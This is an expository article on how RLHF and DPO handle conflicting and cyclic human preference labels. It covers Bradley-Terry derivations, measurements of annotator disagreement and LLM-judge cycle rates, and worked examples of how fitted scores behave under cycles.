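# Conflicting and non-transitive human preferences in language model training: direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning compared

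## How models learn from paired comparisons

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the answers people prefer. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The training data consists of many comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Two methods of learning from these choices are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate network that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the choices themselves, without a separate scoring network.

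Annotators often make conflicting choices because they make mistakes and want different things. A majority can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most of what each method does with such data can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train models to control simulated robots and play Atari games, and other groups soon applied the method to summarising text. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues brought it to general-purpose assistants by using it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

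Developers now combine preference training with other methods. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, they can reward correctness directly. But Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) report in their review of the field, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model on such checks alone, the model mixed languages in its answers. For the next version, DeepSeek added later stages of imitation and preference training.

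### Preference pairs and who supplies them

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking which was preferred. In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the other one (the loser). The label is only relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, and that a model can still learn something from the fact that one is less bad.

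Many pairs come from paid annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is a cheap way to collect many comparisons at once. Professional annotation is still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks.

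Ordinary users also supply comparisons when an application shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Lambert reproduces a request from ChatGPT where the two answers have almost the same content, and it's hard to see what a choice between them would mean. Other language models are the remaining large source. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences. How much of the data behind the newest commercial models comes from people and how much from other models is not public.

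Annotators often mark their choice on a graded scale, from "slightly better" to "much better", but before training, developers commonly reduce this to a label showing only which response was preferred, so a narrow preference looks identical to an overwhelming one. The standard record, the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, also does not identify the annotator.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, one needs a rule connecting choices to quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a single score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

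$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Put differently, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the choice. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time; a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

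Only gaps matter. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed one by convention, shifting the scores so that their annotators' own example answers averaged zero.)

The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a simple account of how people choose. In this account, each answer has a fixed value, which a person perceives with random error, and the person picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The model therefore allows for contradictory labels, but it treats them as the result of random errors around one shared set of values.

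The Bradley-Terry model also makes the win rate for one pair depend on the win rates for others. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gap is 1 in each pair. The gap between A and C must then be 2, which means A must beat C 88% of the time. People's actual choices may not follow this pattern.

### RLHF: fit the scores, then chase them

RLHF starts with a language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. A language model is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

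Developers then fit a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is usually a copy of a language model with its final layer replaced. Its parameters $\phi$ are chosen to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This method fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, so conflicting labels on the same pair partly cancel. With 70 labels for A, 30 for B and no other comparisons affecting the scores, A's score settles 0.85 above B's, which corresponds to a 70%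 chance of preferring A.

Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset to train InstructGPT's reward model, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

With the reward model in hand, the language model is trained to score well without straying too far from where it started:

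$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the current policy. It is zero when the current and reference policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference. The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

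Text is made of discrete tokens, so one can't simply differentiate through the generation of an answer. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the policy generate answers, scoring them with the reward model, and raising the probability of those that score better than expected. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Training is on-policy, meaning that it uses answers sampled from the current policy rather than a fixed dataset of answers written earlier.

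### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is awkward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the reinforcement-learning problem has an exact solution in theory, and uses that solution to remove the reward model.

Take a single prompt and any reward function $r$. Since KL is itself an average over answers from $\pi$, the objective is to maximise the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ makes this a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ lets the reward move inside the logarithm:

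$$\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1 over all answers. They don't, but dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. Call the resulting distribution $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is

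$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy reweights the reference policy, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ favours the better answer by 2.7 to 1, the same odds as in the human choices. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise to about 22,000 to 1.

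One can't use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be turned around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference policy did, plus a constant for the prompt. And the Bradley-Terry model only looks at differences between rewards for the same prompt. In the difference the constant cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains policies and nothing else. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, evaluated at answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. Fitting the formula by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

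$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss above, with $s_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score $r_\phi$. Rafailov and colleagues call $s_\theta$ the implicit reward. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

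Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the size of the step depends on how wrong the model is. A pair that the implicit rewards order wrongly by a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.88, while a pair ordered correctly by the same gap gets 0.12. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions. It is also much simpler to run, since it learns from a fixed dataset and generates no text during training. This simplicity has drawbacks, and the two methods can produce different models even from the same comparisons.

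RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. RLHF uses it to fit the reward model, and DPO uses it at the step where the constant cancels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, describes two approximations in RLHF. RLHF replaces comparisons with individual scores, then relies on a reward model to score answers outside its training data. DPO keeps the first approximation but removes the second. Neither method can therefore reproduce a cycle of preferences, because no set of scores fits one.

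### Four kinds of conflict

"Conflicting preferences" can mean several quite different things, and a method that copes with one may do badly with another.

Label noise is the simplest source of conflict between labels. The annotator has a preference, but the label fails to record it, for example because they were tired, misread the question or clicked the wrong button. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) describes such labels as samples from people's true preferences as distorted by cognitive errors and social biases. On this view, there is a right label, and the training method should recover it.

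A split vote on one pair is different from a labelling error. Suppose sixty people prefer the short answer, forty prefer the long one, and all hundred report their preferences accurately. The pair then has no single correct label, and someone has to decide how the model should account for the preference of the other forty.

Labelling errors and real disagreement can be impossible to tell apart in the data. If 1,000 labels on one pair split 700 for A and 300 for B, everyone may prefer A and 30% of the labels may be mistakes, or 30% of people may really prefer B. A reward model fitted to that pair alone learns the same reward gap of 0.85 in both cases, though the first calls for a language model that always answers A and the second arguably doesn't.

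A cycle needs at least three answers, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. One person can produce a cycle, for example by attending to different qualities in different comparisons. Suppose A is the shortest and least accurate answer, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is in between. A reader who ignores small differences in accuracy will choose A over B and B over C because the preferred answer is shorter each time, but will choose C over A because the difference in accuracy is too large to ignore.

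More surprisingly, a group can produce a cycle when every member of it is perfectly consistent. Let three people rank three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; the third C, A, B. Now ask all three about each pair:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

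The majority preferences form a cycle. Zeng and colleagues use this pattern to show why pooled data can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if the model would be acceptable for each annotator separately. Keeping only one person's labels would avoid the problem, but it would discard two thirds of the data and ignore the other two people's preferences.

Finally, people may disagree because they belong to groups with different tastes. Experienced programmers might consistently want terse code, for example, while beginners consistently want every line explained. On any one pair this looks like a split vote, but across many prompts the same people take the same side. A method that used data on who made each choice could therefore give each group what it wants, but a dataset containing only prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses doesn't record who chose.

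These kinds overlap. Groups with different tastes produce split votes, and three groups of equal size with the rankings in the table produce a cycle. The kinds are still worth separating because they differ in what counts as a good outcome. With noise, there is a best answer, but errors obscure it. In a cycle, every answer loses to some other answer. With groups, each group may have its own best answer.

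### Two ways of naming a winner

Voting theorists have studied such majorities since the eighteenth century, and two of their ideas help us judge what a trained model has learned.

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer by majority vote when they are compared one pair at a time. There may be no such answer, as in the three-person cycle, where A loses to C, B loses to A and C loses to B.

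An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against its opponents. Every answer has a score, regardless of which answers the majority prefers. In the cycle, each answer beats one opponent two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, so all three score one half.

The Condorcet winner and the answer with the highest Borda score can differ even without a cycle. Suppose three people rank A, B, C and two people rank B, C, A. The same majority of three to two prefers A to both B and C, so A is the Condorcet winner, with a Borda score of 60%. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for a Borda score of 70%. If C, which nobody ranks first, is removed, A leads B by 60% to 40%, although no one has changed their mind about A and B.

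## How often human judgements conflict, and why

People who compare the same two answers often choose differently. Measuring how often this happens requires several labels for each pair, but dataset builders often publish only the merged result. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the separate labels behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. It found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

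Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A version that gives more weight to large disagreements is low for both MultiPref (0.27) and HelpSteer2 (0.39).

Some of this disagreement is about whether either answer is better at all. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. After the researchers dropped one annotator who agreed less with the rest, the remaining five had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. When a dataset forces a choice, many of those ties become nearly random labels.

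One label per pair is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares single raters with panels of eight to ten. Across 100 text prompts, a single rater picked the panel's winner 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The figure was 49% for the fifth of prompts with the narrowest margins and 78% for the fifth with the widest.

Training data often shows less disagreement than this because its builders remove the worst conflicts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, has three to five annotators for each pair. Its builders excluded pairs with large disagreements from reward-model training, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

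### What annotators disagree about

Removing disagreements would be harmless if most of them were mistakes. Zhang and colleagues read samples of divergent pairs from both datasets and sorted the apparent causes into ten types in four classes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
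| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
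| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which answer was better. They also disagreed over an underspecified prompt that asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a server and the other acted as one by displaying a command prompt, both of which are fair readings of the request.

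The errors in the last row are mistakes in the answers, such as a false claim that one annotator notices and another misses or doesn't mind. They are not labelling errors, although missing a mistake can lead to one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error.

That conclusion goes a little further than the method allows. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and when three of them labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A difference in length makes a disagreement understandable, but it doesn't show that the two annotators have settled views about length, or that either would choose the same way next week.

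Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many annotators have no settled view to report. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. In their view, some labels record no opinion at all, while others record a preference that the annotator formed on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. Some annotators do have firm preferences but understand the question differently. For example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

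These causes of disagreement call for different responses. A label given without an opinion is noise, but there is no true preference for a training method to recover, as there is after a misclick. Annotators who interpret "helpful" differently look like groups with different tastes, yet clearer instructions might resolve their disagreement. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from datasets of human ratings, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on who is counted, but it doesn't follow that the remaining annotators were right, because an inconsistent annotator may also hold a minority view.

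### What it takes to find a cycle

Two labels are enough to reveal a disagreement over one pair of answers, but finding a cycle requires a label for every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt. Datasets with only two answers per prompt therefore can't contain cycles. A single ranking can't contain one either, so when InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers, no individual annotator's labels could form a cycle.

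The classic evidence that individuals can prefer in circles is a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky, *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In one experiment, participants chose between pairs of gambles from a series of five, in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. They tended to take the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series and the chances looked much alike, but the safer gamble when the two came from opposite ends and the difference in chances was plain. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, and he gave them each comparison 20 times.

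Repetition matters because people don't always make the same choice twice, so Tversky used a standard called weak stochastic transitivity. If someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least half the time. Later critics pointed out that chance can still affect the result a lot with 20 repetitions. Someone who chooses A over B 55% of the time in the long run will quite often choose B in more than half of 20 trials. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed a test that allows for this, and attributed most of the apparent violations in Tversky's data to sampling error.

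With only a few labels per pair, false cycles are common. If a person picks at random between A and B, B and C, and A and C, there are eight possible patterns of choice, and two of them are cycles. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) notes that a random annotator therefore looks consistent 75% of the time. False cycles can also be common when the population has real preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, so that 69% prefer A to C. This population has no cycle, but if one randomly chosen person labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 22% of the time. The majority labels form a cycle 16% of the time with five labels per pair, and less than 0.1% of the time with 101.

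A test that finds no significant violation of transitivity does not show that preferences are consistent, because there may be too little data to detect a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test, requiring positive evidence of a consistent order. Its simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons for each pair, whereas preference datasets usually have one to five.

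Other critics of Tversky, including Michel Regenwetter, questioned the standard itself, because a person might hold several consistent rankings and switch between them depending on mood or what they happen to notice. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes this mixture model alongside weak stochastic transitivity. A person who used the three rankings in the previous section's voting example equally often would choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. They would fail Tversky's standard even though they never held a circular preference.

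Such switching can't explain every cycle. A consistent ranking can include at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Whatever mixture of rankings a person uses, the rates at which they express the three preferences can't add up to more than 200%. Switching could therefore produce a cycle in which they express each preference 60% of the time, but not 70%. The same limit applies to a population of consistent people, provided the same population judges every pair.

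### Cycle rates for people and for models

Few studies, if any, have measured how often human labels of answers to the same prompt form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Researchers who want cyclic data have had to construct it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), for example, did this by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one pair of answers to the next.

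Even a very large collection of human labels may not help measure how often human preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but reports cycle rates only for language models acting as judges. Its largest source derives its labels from the scores of posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Such labels can't contain cycles, even if the voters' preferences did, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C.

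For model judges there are several measurements. They bear directly on training wherever models supply the labels.

| Study | Questions from | Judge | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | LFQA-HP-1M | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | AlpacaEval | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% |
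| | | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the studies differ in how they handle answer order, ties and triples that can't form a cycle. For example, if A and C both beat B, there is no cycle whichever of A and C wins. Leaving such triples out raises a random judge's rate of cycles from 25% to 50%.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked most closely at the causes in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They showed each pair of answers to the judge in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles at close to the 25% rate expected from coin flips, and in more than 96% of cases the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. Its cycle rate was highest, at 8.5%, when the three models that wrote the answers were about equally good, which is where one would expect errors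 to matter most. Some cycles remained even when reversing the order changed none of its verdicts, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), the larger of two Llama models also produced fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same tendency across 20 models choosing between Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. The judges in the table are now old models, and current ones may well do better. None of these rates can be used as an estimate of the human rate, because people don't share all the models' weaknesses, and a pool of human labels mixes many people's tastes.

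### What 1.8 million leaderboard votes reveal

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, has far more human votes than any of these datasets. Its leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each language model can be given a single score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption on 1.8 million votes over 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

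They added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of model $i$ beating model $j$ become

$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two models' scores. Unrelated models have a multiplier of 1. If one score per model were enough, related models would have a multiplier of 1 too. Instead, leaving out ties, Bakshi and colleagues estimated 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns an expected win rate of 70% into 76%.

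For example, the larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, more than the 60.3% expected from their results against shared opponents. This is probably because related models write similar answers, so voters decide on the few details that differ. Their individual tastes then matter less, and the better model wins more reliably. Votes between versions of one model also end in ties more often (44%) than votes between unrelated models (35%).

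The effect is smaller if each tie counts as half a win for each model, which lowers the largest multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the effect was weaker but in the same direction.

These results show that the Bradley-Terry model gets the size of the odds wrong, but they don't show cycles. All the multipliers are positive, so the language model with the higher score is still the favourite in every pair. If A scores above B and B above C, A is still the favourite against C. The correction barely changes the leaderboard's order.

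Bakshi and colleagues also tested a more flexible statistical model, which can represent cycles, on votes it hadn't seen. Its average prediction error was at most about 0.02% lower than the plain Bradley-Terry model's, and it did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models missing from its training data. If strong cycles were common among the Arena's language models, the more flexible model should have improved predictions by more.

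Two other studies of Arena votes found signs of intransitivity. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examined 15,001 decisive votes and measured the part of the log-odds that no set of scores can fit. Sampling noise alone can produce some of this, so the study compared the real votes with votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, and found that the real votes depart from the one-score rule. The part that scores can't fit may arise without a cycle of majorities, for example from multipliers like those above, although it is often called cyclic.

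Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a cycle of majorities in votes on tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They inferred the cycle from raw win rates, so it may be partly sampling error. Every dataset they examined still had a Condorcet winner, a model that beat all the others, and in this case it was Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cycle among lower-ranked answers or models can coexist with a Condorcet winner, but *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there must be a cycle when there is no Condorcet winner.

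The Arena compares whole models over many prompts, while preference training compares single answers to one prompt. Averaging over prompts can hide cycles. If models A, B and C form a cycle on one prompt and the opposite cycle on another, their average win rates may be even. Xu and colleagues saw cycles on individual prompts but none between whole models when they judged each pair of answers in both orders. Averaging can also create cycles. Suppose everyone ranks the models A, B, C on coding prompts, B, C, A on poems and C, A, B on medical questions. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the whole models form a cycle, yet a reward model could fit the preferences on every prompt perfectly.

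For the same reason, the multipliers may not apply to single answers. Bakshi and colleagues looked for a similar effect in human comparisons of summaries, where two summaries from the same policy are closely related. They estimated a multiplier of 1.17 but found no clear effect in the dataset's training portion alone, and they consider the question open.

### Are cycles noise?

Some developers treat cycles as bad data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, describes cycles as clusters of inconsistent labels, which its process corrects or gives less weight. Measurements from model judges fit this view fairly well. Cycles are more frequent when the answers are close in quality, the judge is weak, or the order of the answers affects the verdict. In a dataset with one human label per pair, noise alone can produce about as many cycles as random guessing.

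Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that cycles often come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. They gave seven language models every pair from sets of 50 items many times, varying the wording and order. The models judged jokes, chose who should die in dilemmas about a runaway car, and compared city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that a model had one ranking with independent random errors. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. When they fitted the mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas, it needed the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings.

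Their test is stricter than a test for cycles. It requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Closely related answers can fail that requirement without forming a cycle. For example, A might beat B 66% of the time because the two are nearly alike, while B beats C 51% of the time and A beats C 63%. The factual tasks also make it hard to read each ranking as a set of values. City populations have one correct order, yet the mixture for one model, OLMo 3 7B, needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings of them. Different ways of guessing seem a likelier explanation than different values. The human answers come from many people, so several rankings may just reflect several kinds of person.

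Groups can produce cycles without anyone making an error, as in the previous section's table, and the groups needn't be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that with those three rankings the majorities form a cycle whenever each group has less than half the population. With groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the three majorities are 55%, 65% and 80%. A single person can also produce a cycle without error by changing criteria between pairs, so Amidei warns that a cycle is weak evidence of carelessness when annotators are told to judge only "overall quality". Annotators for preference datasets often get little more instruction than that.

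Having people repeat their comparisons could separate these explanations. If a cycle is due to noise, it should disappear or change direction when the same person judges the same three answers again. If it is due to shifting criteria, it should tend to return in the same direction. A cycle that comes from combining groups with different preferences should appear in the totals but not in any individual's labels. Testing this would require a dataset that tracks who gave each label and has each person judge every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt several times.

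## What a single score does with a cycle or a divided majority

Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Scores that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which puts A's score above itself. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because it fixes the size of each gap as well as its direction. A two-to-one preference calls for a gap of log 2, about 0.69. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, add up these gaps around the cycle. The data call for a total of 3 log 2, about 2.08, but for any scores at all

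$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0.$$

Training continues despite this contradiction. Maximum likelihood finds the scores that make the labels most probable, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce higher-scoring answers without correcting for the contradiction. DPO has the same problem because its implicit reward is also one number per answer.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

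Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times people compared answers $i$ and $j$, and $P(i \succ j)$ the share of those comparisons that $i$ won. Setting the derivative of the reward-model loss to zero gives one equation for each answer:

$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) \;=\; \sum_{j} n_{ij}\,P(i \succ j).$$

The right side is the number of comparisons that $i$ actually won, and the left side is the number that the fitted scores predict. The fitted scores therefore match each answer's total number of wins, even though their predictions may be wrong for every pair.

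If each pair in the cycle above is compared 100 times, every answer wins about 67 times against one opponent and 33 times against the other, or 100 times out of 200. Equal scores predict the same total, so the three fitted scores are equal. The average loss is then 0.693, the same as for guessing, whereas a model with a separate probability for each pair could reach 0.637. In reinforcement learning, changing the policy doesn't raise the reward when the scores are equal, so the KL penalty keeps the policy at the reference policy. DPO also ends at the reference policy, because its implicit rewards are equal only when the policy keeps the reference policy's proportions. With either method, a model that gave answer A 80% of the time before training will still do so afterwards.

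That may be a tolerable response to a perfect cycle, but it depends on the equal counts. Suppose the dataset holds 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C, and only 10 of C with A, with the same two-thirds majorities as before. By symmetry the scores are $s$, 0 and $-s$, and the equation for A becomes

$$100\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \sigma(s)\right) = 10\left(\sigma(2s) - \tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

The solution is $s \approx 0.52$, so A now ranks far above C, although C beats A.

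| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 63% |
| B over C | 67% | 63% |
| C over A | 67% | 26% |

If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, the trained policy gives A about 51% at $\beta = 1$ and over 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the dataset contains so few comparisons of C with A that ranking that pair wrongly adds little to the loss. The answer that loses the rare comparison comes out on top, so B would win if A and B were the rare pair, and C would win if B and C were.

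Unequal counts do not cause this problem when the Bradley-Terry model is true. The true scores then balance the equation for each pair, whatever the counts, and having few comparisons of a pair only makes the estimates less precise. The problem arises when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. The fitted scores then cannot match the preference rates for all pairs, and the choice of pairs to compare determines where the errors fall.

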